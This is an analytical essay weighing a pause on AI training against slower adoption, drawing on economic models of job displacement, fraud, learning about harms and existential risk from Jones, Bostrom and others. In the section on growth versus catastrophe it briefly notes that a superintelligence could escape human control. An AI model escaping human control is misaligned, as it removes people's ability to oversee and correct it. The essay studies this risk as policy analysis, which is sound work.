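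Losses to scams that use AI could be much higher than the $893 million the FBI counted, because victims often can't tell that a voice or a video is fake. That count includes only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. But it may also include losses that would have happened without AI, since a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write to his victims might have written to them anyway, less fluently. The number that matters for a pause is the increase caused by AI, which the FBI's method can't measure.

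Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the known AI-assisted fraud would have happened without AI, it would account for only about a fifth of that rise. The rest could come from fraud in which the use of AI went unrecognised, better reporting and ordinary growth in crime.

Americans aged 60 and over reported the largest losses to internet crime of all kinds, at $7.7 billion, compared with $4.6 billion among people in their thirties and forties. Many of these older victims may never have used a chatbot. Slower adoption by the public would do little to protect them, because it wouldn't slow down criminals. A training pause would leave criminals with tools that already write fluent letters and imitate voices, so it could at most prevent fakes from becoming more convincing. Checks by banks and phone companies look more useful than either measure.

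Cyberattacks depend more on the strength of the model, because finding an unknown flaw in a program takes more skill than writing a fake email. The figures on losses are poor because they include only what people reported and don't show how much involved AI. For 2025, the FBI records $435 million in losses from data breaches and another $1.3 billion from breaches of personal data.

Defenders can use the same models. A hospital's software supplier, for example, can search its own code for flaws and repair them before a criminal finds them. Whether a stronger model helps or harms depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly customers install the repairs. If defenders get it six months early, its release could make the hospital safer, but if everyone gets it on the same day and the hospital takes three months to update, criminals have that long to attack. Pausing public release while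 giving defenders early access could therefore do more good than pausing training, which would deny defenders the model too.

### Errors and accidents

Most AI errors are small and private. For example, an accountant might send a letter that cites an invented tax rule, and the firm apologises when the client complains. The number of such errors is the number of uses times the share in which a mistake gets through. If a firm sends 1,000 letters a month and 2% contain a mistake that nobody catches before sending, 20 clients get bad letters. If a better model halves the error rate to 1% but the firm then uses it for 3,000 letters a month, the number rises to 30.

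People also check a tool's work less as they come to trust it. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of code changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company didn't have to reverse more of its changes, so the AI reviewers may have caught enough of the faults. But a later failure could be expensive, and spotting such faults takes the skills that Shen and Tamkin found had weakened.

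A training pause could therefore increase or reduce this harm. Users would go without more accurate models, but they would also have fewer reasons to give AI harder work. Slower adoption would more reliably reduce the number of AI errors, but it would also bring back the errors people make without AI, which are worse in some uses.

Driving is the clearest case. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the difference is so large that even a substantial error would leave its cars with fewer injury crashes.

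For driving software, slower adoption means more injuries, many of them to pedestrians and passengers who had no say. A pause aimed at large language models might not affect driving software. The result is also weak evidence about chatbots, because a car maker can compare crashes per mile with a long record of human driving, but nobody keeps a comparable record of errors in, for example, tax advice.

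### What remains uncounted

AI's effect on skills is probably the largest gap in the evidence. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that usage records show which tasks people do with AI but not whether they are getting better at doing them alone. Experiments test this, but on small groups and for short periods. Fan proposes linking users' records, with their consent, to independent tests, while randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether AI is making the population less skilled.

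The effects on jobs and skills could also compound. A firm that hires fewer juniors and lets them learn less will have fewer experienced people in ten years to check AI's work. No study has run long enough to test this, and by the time a firm noticed the shortage, it might struggle to find anyone to train new juniors.

Some benefits also go uncounted. When a bank's software blocks a fraudulent transfer, or a supplier repairs a security flaw before anyone exploits it, the customer has nothing to report to the FBI. Counting hours saved makes AI look better than it is, but counting successful crimes makes it look worse because the prevented ones are left out.

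### Which policy would reduce which harm

The entries for skills, cyberattacks and everyday errors are the least certain, because each depends on how people would use a stronger model.

| Harm | What it grows with | Who bears it | Can people undo it? | Would slower adoption help? | Would a training pause help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer first jobs | Adoption by firms, and the range of tasks AI can take over | Young job-seekers | Partly | Yes, if people use the time to retrain | Only against further losses |
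| Weaker skills | The number of people who ask for ready answers | Users, and later their employers and clients | Unknown after years of use | Yes, though better tools might help more | Unclear |
| Loneliness | The number of users | Users and the people they would have talked to | Probably | Slightly | Little |
| Fraud | The number of criminals with cheap tools | Victims, especially older people | Often not | No | Only against more convincing fakes |
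| Cyberattacks | The strength of the model | Organisations and their customers | Sometimes | Little | Yes, unless defenders would gain more from the stronger model |
| Everyday errors | The number of uses, and how little people check | Users and their clients | Usually, if someone notices | Yes, where people make fewer errors than AI | Unclear |
| Road injuries | Human driving, where driverless cars are safer | Everyone on the road | Often not | No, it would add injuries | No |

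## How the speed of adoption changes the balance

Suppose two countries eventually hand the same third of their work to the same AI tools, one over fifteen years and the other over four. The faster country gets the benefits sooner, but it has to find new work for as many displaced people in less than a third of the time. It also has less time to find out which uses are harmful before everyone depends on them.

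Economists who have modelled both problems disagree about whether to slow down, mostly because they assume different things about how people retrain and how society learns about harm.

### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, assumes that AI will eventually automate 35% of work and that a tenth of this has already happened. The rest follows the logistic curve, so the flow of newly displaced workers is

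$$\Phi = \bar{\imath}\,\kappa\, a(1-a)$$

where $\bar{\imath}$ is the share of work that AI eventually automates, $a$ is the fraction of that share already automated and $\kappa$ is the speed. The product $a(1-a)$ is largest at the halfway point, where it equals a quarter. The peak flow is therefore

$$\Phi_{\max} = \frac{\bar{\imath}\,\kappa}{4}$$

With a $\kappa$ of 0.30, adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and displacement peaks at $0.35 \times 0.30 / 4$, or about 2.6% of the workforce a year. With a $\kappa$ of 1, the same rise takes 4.4 years and displacement peaks at 8.75% a year. Either way, 31.5% of the workforce loses its current work.

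Displaced workers then need courses, counselling and credentials, and the economy can provide only so much of these each year. The number who successfully move to new work in a year is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-1.26\,U/Z}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number of people in the queue and $Z$ is the most the system can handle. With almost no queue, a worker takes between nine and ten months on average. If the queue grows to a full year's capacity, the average rises to about 17 months, and at four years' capacity it is about four years.

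Some people leave the labour force before then, for instance by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. In the model, workers compare the value of leaving with that of staying in the queue. Staying is less attractive when the queue is long, or when many retrained workers rush into the same jobs and push down wages there.

In the main scenario, the system can handle 2.6% of the workforce a year, the same as the slow path's peak. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast path, or from about 2.5% to 8.2% of the whole workforce.

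The 8% comes from a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. The rate was about 4% for people under 35 and 18% for those aged 55 to 67. The survey recorded people's status at a single point in time, so it can't show how many had left permanently.

### What the faster path has to earn

The faster path also brings AI's benefits sooner, which could make up for these losses. Levy Yeyati calculates that, counting only market output, full adoption would have to raise labour productivity 12.0% above its starting level for the faster path to break even with the slower one. About 8.1 points of that make up for the lost work of people who leave, and 3.8 for the time people spend retraining and waiting.

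The break-even gain is lower in the welfare calculation because people value time outside work. Based on an experiment with job applicants, Levy Yeyati values that time at 58% of the earnings given up. This reduces the loss from people leaving to 42% of 8.1 points, or 3.4. Adding the 3.8 points for waiting gives a break-even gain of 7.2%.

AI may or may not meet that threshold, since the estimates of its ten-year effect discussed earlier range from around 1% to almost 20%. Levy Yeyati uses a range of 4.1% to 9.4%, based on OECD work. At 9.4%, the faster path passes the welfare test but fails the output test.

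The bar also depends on how many people the retraining system can handle, and the relationship isn't a simple one.

| Capacity, as a share of the workforce per year | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

With plenty of capacity, even fast adoption creates only a moderate queue, so speed does little harm. As capacity shrinks, the fast path creates a much longer queue than the slow one, and the bar rises. But once capacity is very low, slow adoption overwhelms the system too. At a capacity of 1.31%, 24% of displaced workers leave on the slow path, compared with 45% on the fast one. With even less capacity, so many leave on the slow path that speeding up adds less to the damage.

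Countries with hardly any retraining therefore face the highest total losses, even though the figures at the bottom of the table fall. Those figures measure only the extra loss from fast adoption. In such a country, slowing adoption without adding retraining places would help less than one might hope. Doubling retraining capacity from its level in the main scenario lowers the welfare bar from 7.2% to 3.4%.

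Nobody has measured this capacity, which is the model's biggest weakness. The main American federal programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, far fewer than the more than four million people who make up 2.6% of the American workforce. But most people who change occupation do not use that programme, so the true figure could be almost anywhere in the table. Levy Yeyati treats capacity as a scenario and also assumes, rather than estimates, how the queue slows people down.

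The assumption that AI will eventually automate 35% of work matters nearly as much. If the share is 25%, the welfare bar falls to 3.8%, and at 45% it rises to 9.9%. Automating a third of work also probably wouldn't push a third of workers out of their jobs. So far the clearest sign of damage is that some firms are hiring fewer junior workers. If firms shrink mostly by not replacing people who leave, fewer experienced workers will need retraining, but more graduates will need a first job.

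The speeds are plausible, since Microsoft's figures fit a $\kappa$ of 0.26 for the world and 0.67 for South Korea. But visiting a chatbot doesn't by itself displace workers, so automation is probably spreading more slowly than chatbot use.

A training pause might shorten the queue slightly by temporarily reducing the share of work AI can take over. Levy Yeyati's comparison leaves out this effect because it holds that share constant.

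Other economists have found reasons to slow automation without assuming a fixed limit on retraining. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) model displaced workers who move to new jobs slowly and can't borrow enough to get by in the meantime. The best speed of automation in their model is well below the market speed, and slowing down raises welfare by 4%. Slowing down still brings sizeable gains when the government offers generous social insurance. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2022) work out temporary taxes that would spread the shock of automation over time. They apply the same method to Colombia's opening to trade in 1990 and conclude that it should have been more gradual.

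### When time reveals the harm

Job losses are obvious to the workers affected, but other harms may take years to notice, and by then it may be hard to stop using the tool. A school that has built its lessons around a chatbot, for example, might struggle to remove it even after learning that pupils do worse with it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology at that point can't switch back, and those industries suffer damage worth one to five times what the technology produces.

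Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring. If $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming, then after $t$ quiet years

$$\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = 0.25\, e^{-0.05t}$$

so $\mu$ falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years and 8% after twenty. The crucial assumption is that this reassurance arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. A society that waits gives up some output but learns just as much, and it avoids getting stuck. The industries where a disaster would do least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

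In the example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because the damage also grows with the technology's power. With a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of $1/(0.04-0.026)$, or about 71 times its first-year amount. At 3.8% growth, the present value is 500 times the first-year amount. Faster growth also makes the benefits more valuable, but most of them lie so far in the future that a few years' delay loses little.

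This result holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, people would eventually want the technology even after a disaster, and faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

The 40 and 60 years depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% risk by doubling a median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI researchers, to allow for less extreme harms. They also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so people lose little by waiting at first. By their formula, no industry should switch for about 18 years in the slower-growth case. If the technology began 20% better, the first industries should switch after about three years, but full adoption would still take around 35. AI tools already save some people a lot of time, so the long initial wait is hard to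 defend, though the case for taking decades to reach full adoption is stronger.

The assumption about learning is more fragile. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early use might teach society something, but leave that possibility for future work.

### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to discover any harm.

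Suppose a tool brings $1 billion of benefits a year but has a 40% chance of also doing $3 billion of damage a year. Using it for one year has an expected value of $1 - 0.4 \times 3$, or minus $0.2 billion, so a cautious government might refuse. But if a year of full use would reveal for certain whether the tool is harmful, everyone could stop using it if it is, and there is a 60% chance that it is harmless and brings another $1 billion in a second year. Ignoring discounting, adopting now is worth $-0.2 + 0.6$, or $0.4 billion.

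The value of waiting depends on how people learn whether the tool is safe. If they can discover the harm only by using the tool, the government knows no more after a year, still refuses to adopt it, and gains nothing. If any harm would become known over time even without use, the government can wait a year and adopt the tool only if it is safe, which is worth $0.6 billion.

| How people learn about the harm | Can they stop using the tool? | Adopt fully now | Wait a year |
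|---|---|---|---|
| Through use | Yes | **$0.4 billion** | $0 |
| With time | Yes | $0.4 billion | **$0.6 billion** |
| Through use | No | −$0.4 billion | **$0** |
| With time | No | −$0.4 billion | **$0.6 billion** |

In the top two rows, changing nothing except the way people learn reverses the answer. More generally, with a discount factor $\delta$, benefit $b$ and damage $d$, Gans finds that full adoption is best if the probability of harm is below

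$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

(His 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the algebra in its proof gives a plus.) In the example, the limit is 50% without discounting. If people could not learn, it would be $b/d$, or 33%. Between those figures, people should accept an expected loss in the first year for what they will learn.

If people can't stop using the tool, full adoption now is a mistake in both bottom rows, but a partial start can still make sense. If the chance of harm is 35% instead of 40%, and people can learn about the harm only by using the tool, the best choice in this example is to start at a little under half of full adoption. That gives a decent chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent.

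Neither kind of learning suits every harm from AI. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for products such as medicines but can miss how people change their behaviour once a tool is widely used. For instance, a test might show that a chatbot makes homework easier to fake, but not how schools and pupils would eventually adapt.

But his model probably exaggerates how much we learn from mass adoption. The trials on skills and loneliness found signs of harm without it, and American payroll records and government surveys still conflict about jobs despite it. In the model, full use settles the question after one period, but in practice someone has to collect good data and compare users with similar non-users, which becomes harder once almost everyone is a user.

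Gans also describes the 2023 open letter as a call for a pause in adoption, but it asked for a pause in training. During a training pause, society would keep learning about existing models through use and with time, but it would learn less about stronger ones. Gans's argument is much stronger against a ban on use, because that would stop learning through use altogether.

### A limit on growth per year

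A regulator rarely knows in advance which kind of learning applies, and AI companies usually know more about their products than the regulator does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works reasonably well anyway. In their model, a firm decides each year how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. It learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time. The firm gains more than society if the technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly.

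The resulting rule is an adaptive speed limit. Each year, the regulator sets the limit at the level it would scale the technology up to if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm can scale up to the limit without paying a tax, but no further. The regulator revises the limit as evidence comes in.

The main theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case outcome across everything the firm might know or learn. One half of the argument is that the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no tax or contract could do better than the regulator's own best plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan delivers.

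The speed limit also always does at least as well for society as the regulator's plan. A firm that goes right up to the limit carries out that plan. If a firm chooses to go slower, perhaps because its own tests have turned up a problem, then waiting is good for society too. The firm is keener to scale up than society is, so it wouldn't hold back something that society would be better off having sooner.

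Suppose the limit lets a company grow from one million users to two million this year, and the company stops at 1.5 million after finding that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The regulator didn't know about the advice and didn't need to know about it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. Their results still hold if the extra time lets people fix problems as well as discover them.

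The argument depends on the firm being too eager. That fairly describes a company racing to sell a product, but not a hospital that avoids a useful diagnostic tool because it fears lawsuits, and a cap does not speed up the hospital. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals abroad who ignore the cap. Finally, the cap's worst-case guarantee can lead to worse results in good cases, because a company with convincing private evidence that its product is safe must still obey the cap until the regulator learns enough to raise it.

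The theorem also doesn't determine how high the limit should be. A pause is a speed limit of zero, which would be right only if the regulator's best plan were to stand still. Looking back from June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from them. That is their reading of events and doesn't follow from the mathematics, and it relies on hindsight that the letter's signatories didn't have.

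A regulator also has to choose what to limit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares rules that fix how a laboratory divides its computing power with a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. Fixing the division makes the dates of new models predictable, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. Under a ceiling on risk, the laboratory has to slow down for as long as it needs to stay below the ceiling, so the dates become uncertain instead. Slowing down does not by itself make each step to a stronger model safer, and it adds months of exposure to existing models, so the extra time has to produce enough safety research to offset that exposure.

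### When a firm would choose to adopt

Firms don't always adopt AI quickly. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a small pilot or wait. Full deployment brings benefits immediately, but the firm can't recover what it spent on installation, and its system may gain only part of the improvement in later AI models. A pilot costs less than full deployment and builds skills the firm can use later, while waiting costs nothing but builds no skills.

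In one of Tewari's examples, a firm expects AI to become 1.8 times as capable. If its system would capture only 20% of the improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117 in the model's units, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the system could capture 80%, full deployment would be worth 0.358 and the firm should choose it. If the firm instead expects AI to become 2.4 times as capable, and its system would still capture only 20% of the improvement, the value of full deployment rises to only 0.016, while the value of a pilot rises to 0.726. Faster progress can therefore make a firm more interested in AI but less willing to commit to today's version.

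The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI. The model has only two periods and treats competition as a simple cost of delay. But the basic logic is familiar, since people often put off buying a computer when a better one is coming. By the same logic, a training pause could speed up adoption rather than slow it, because firms would have less reason to wait for better models.

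Suppose the accounting firm could rebuild its procedures around today's chatbot for $150,000 and save $100,000 a year for the next two years, for a net gain of $50,000. It expects a model next year that would save $300,000 but require its own $150,000 rebuild. Waiting for that model would net $150,000, while rebuilding twice would net $100,000, so the firm waits. If a training pause rules out the new model, the firm rebuilds now.

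The pause leads the firm to adopt a year earlier, but leaves it $100,000 worse off than it would have been with the new model. Firms for which today's tools are useless would still not adopt them. Nobody knows how many firms of each kind there are, so it is uncertain whether a training pause would speed up or slow down adoption overall.

Tewari's model leaves out costs that fall on other people, but in Levy Yeyati's they are large. Displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs society 2.51 years of average earnings. The displaced worker bears 1.22 of these, and the other 1.29 fall on people in the same queue, who wait longer because of the added worker.

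Five years after the peak, the harm to others is 0.46 years of earnings and the total is 1.22. Discounting explains about a quarter of the fall in the harm to others, and most of the fall happens because the queue is less crowded. At average pay of $74,000 a year, roughly the figure Levy Yeyati uses, postponing one displacement by five years would save society about $95,000. A firm that gains $20,000 by not postponing it, and pays nothing towards the worker's losses, will not postpone it.

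*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) identifies a different cost, the sales that firms lose when dismissed workers spend less. In its model, each firm bears only its own share of that loss. Suppose automating a job saves a firm $30,000 a year, but the dismissed worker then spends $40,000 less in a market that ten firms share equally. The firm loses $4,000 of sales and gains $26,000 overall, while the ten firms together are $10,000 worse off. If every firm acts on this incentive, they automate more than they would have chosen jointly. The effect is weaker if dismissed workers soon find jobs that pay as well.

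Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. The platform would then be among the first to adopt AI, even though it should be among the last. A tax on using AI could correct this if each industry paid according to the harm it might do to others. A single rate for everyone would delay adoption without changing the order.

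Governments rarely have the information they need to set a separate rate for every industry. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a simpler rule, under which low-risk industries can adopt freely but the most dangerous uses are delayed until the technology has a longer track record. Under this rule, an accounting firm could keep drafting letters with its chatbot, while the social media platform would have to wait.

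## Economic growth against the risk of catastrophe

A government can compensate displaced workers or withdraw a harmful chatbot, but an AI disaster that killed everyone would be irreversible. Economists have tried to work out how much risk of such a disaster, if any, faster growth would justify.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. People could misuse it, for instance to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or a superintelligence (an AI much more capable than people) could escape human control. Wider use of today's chatbots for routine work, such as drafting letters at accounting firms, would add very little to either danger. A training pause targets the stronger models that would add more, though people could still misuse existing ones.

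### When to switch the machine off

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for $T$ years and then switch it off. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate $g$ and carries a risk $\delta$ of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all $T$ years is $e^{-\delta T}$, and the survivors consume $c = c_0e^{gT}$ a year from then on. Society therefore chooses $T$ to maximise

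$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

where $u(c)$ is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consumption $c$, and death counts as zero.

One more year of AI raises wellbeing by $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the value of a little extra consumption. It also brings a probability $\delta$ of losing $u(c)$. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

$$\delta\,u(c) = g\,c\,u'(c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

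Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts average annual consumption at about $40,000, so $v$ starts at roughly 6.

If running the AI for a year raises consumption by 10% ($g$) and carries a 1% chance of catastrophe ($\delta$), then $g/\delta$ is 10. The value of what people would lose in a catastrophe, as a multiple of their consumption, is $v$. At first $v$ is 6, so the expected loss is 6% of consumption and the AI is worth running. As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so $v$ rises. They should stop when $v$ reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

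How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If today's consumption is 1, then $v(c) = 6 + \ln c$, and the stopping point is

$$6 + \ln c = 10, \qquad c = e^4 \approx 55, \qquad T = \frac{4}{0.10} = 40 \text{ years}$$

Society would accept a $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or 33%, chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

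Economists measure the fall in the value of extra consumption by a coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$, which is 1 for log utility. If $\gamma$ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter instead of a half. Then $v(c) = 7c - 1$, and

$$7c - 1 = 10, \qquad c = \frac{11}{7} \approx 1.57, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 1.57}{0.10} \approx 4.5 \text{ years}$$

The accepted risk of extinction falls to about 4%, for a 57% rise in consumption.

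If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below 6, and society should never switch the AI on in either case. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sharply the answer changes within the range of reasonable uncertainty.

The same rule gives a break-even point for a pause. If a one-year pause permanently deprives society of a year's growth from AI, the pause must lower the risk of extinction by at least $g/v$ to break even. That is 1.7 percentage points if growth is 10% a year, and 0.3 points if it is 1.8%, the rate Anthropic extrapolated from its chat logs. A smaller reduction would be enough if the economy caught up after the pause.

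### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

When $\gamma$ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model equals $7 - 1/c$. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth, whereas with log utility wellbeing can rise without limit.

Jones's second model treats adopting AI as a single gamble that either kills everyone immediately or brings permanent benefits. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

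| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the limit so much because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer. With $\gamma$ at 2, the formula gives a limit of about 26% for halving the death rate with no extra growth. So, unless people's desire for wealth is almost unlimited, the case for a large gamble depends on the AI improving medicine. It also depends on the assumption that death rates would never fall without the AI. If ordinary research or existing models would produce some of the same treatments, the gamble has less benefit.

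People would also disagree about whether to take the risk because some have more to lose. In the first model, with $\gamma$ at 2 and a 1% annual risk, someone who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for about 11 years, while someone who consumes 1.6 times the average wouldn't want to run it at all.

### The cost of delay in lives

Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include it. The first version of the paper's results on pauses contained a coding error. In the corrected results, some pause is worthwhile under certain assumptions.

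In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on whether to wait before building superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a superintelligence that does what people want could prevent most of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to nearly 62 million avoidable deaths. This holds even if the cures take a decade to develop, because the delay pushes them back too. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where the patient is still in danger without the operation.

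His simplest calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

or when $x$ is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

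This assumes that people must launch now or never. If they can also launch later, the answer depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch today, so about 2% of people would die because of the wait. The two effects nearly cancel, so waiting is barely worthwhile.

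More exactly, if the starting risk is $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$, the best delay in years is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

where $m_0$ is the death rate before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1/1400). If the result is negative, it is best to launch immediately. In the example $r$ is 0.105, and the best delay is eight months.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 95% starting risk |
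|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years in place of the 31, but his formula gives 31.4.)

Long delays are worthwhile only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. The best delay of eight months is also sensitive to Bostrom's other assumptions. Discounting the future by 3% a year extends it to 2.6 years. Also assuming that life after the launch is twice as good reduces it to zero, and adding the assumption that people value each extra year of life slightly less than the one before raises it to 1.1 years.

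### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, developers are five years from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Launching today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. That risk falls by 10% a year until AGI arrives, then at an annual rate of 70% for almost four months and 25% for the following year. The best pause lasts only those first four months, or 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50%.

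In the 20% case, if society could also speed up development, it would do best to reach AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The approach is closer to a pause on release than to the pause on training proposed in the 2023 letter.

The burst of safety progress is an assumption, though it resembles Nora Belrose's argument that a halt would leave researchers with only weak models to study. Even if the assumption is right, researchers would have to keep a dangerous system contained and secure while they worked on it.

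Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. Development might move underground, to less careful countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating. Safety rules could become box-ticking, and the apparatus that enforces them could push the world towards totalitarianism.

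He also worries that a pause could cause a recession, or become permanent. It would prolong the world's exposure to the dangers of existing AI, and better chips and algorithms could produce a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ended. Campaigning for a pause might also radicalise some supporters and lead AI companies to unite defensively and play down the risks.

Several of these failures, such as cheating and secret development, come from weak enforcement. Stricter enforcement would reduce them but make an oppressive control system or a permanent ban more likely. Neither is certain, since governments have controlled nuclear material for decades without creating a global police state. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

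He finds a pause more attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

### What the count of lives leaves out

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people want things other than long and pleasant lives for themselves, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view and wouldn't endorse that part as the whole.

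Others noted that the calculation treats death as the worst outcome, although a powerful AI, or the people who control it, could do worse things to people than kill them. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatments. If only half of humanity did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 720 years, and Bostrom's simple limit would fall only from 97% to 94%. But the other half would be risking their lives without getting the treatments.

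Another objection is that medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. He also suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he sees as one more reason to pause late. Weaker models could help with that research during a training pause, if they are good enough.

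### Future generations

A failed launch would also prevent future generations from existing. Oliver Habryka argued in the same discussion that if earlier generations had cared only about themselves, they would have risked humanity's survival for a very small chance of immortality.

Giving future people even a little weight greatly changes Bostrom's result. One reader asked how long people would wait if they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay lowers life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

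In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence against the risk that some other catastrophe destroys humanity first. The model leaves out ordinary deaths because humanity survives them. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the same starting risk and rate of safety progress would justify waiting about 29 years. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

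In Jones's models, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With $\gamma$ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and there would be more of them. But this again compares getting longer lives with never getting them. If a pause only postpones them, a society that cares about the distant future loses little by waiting.

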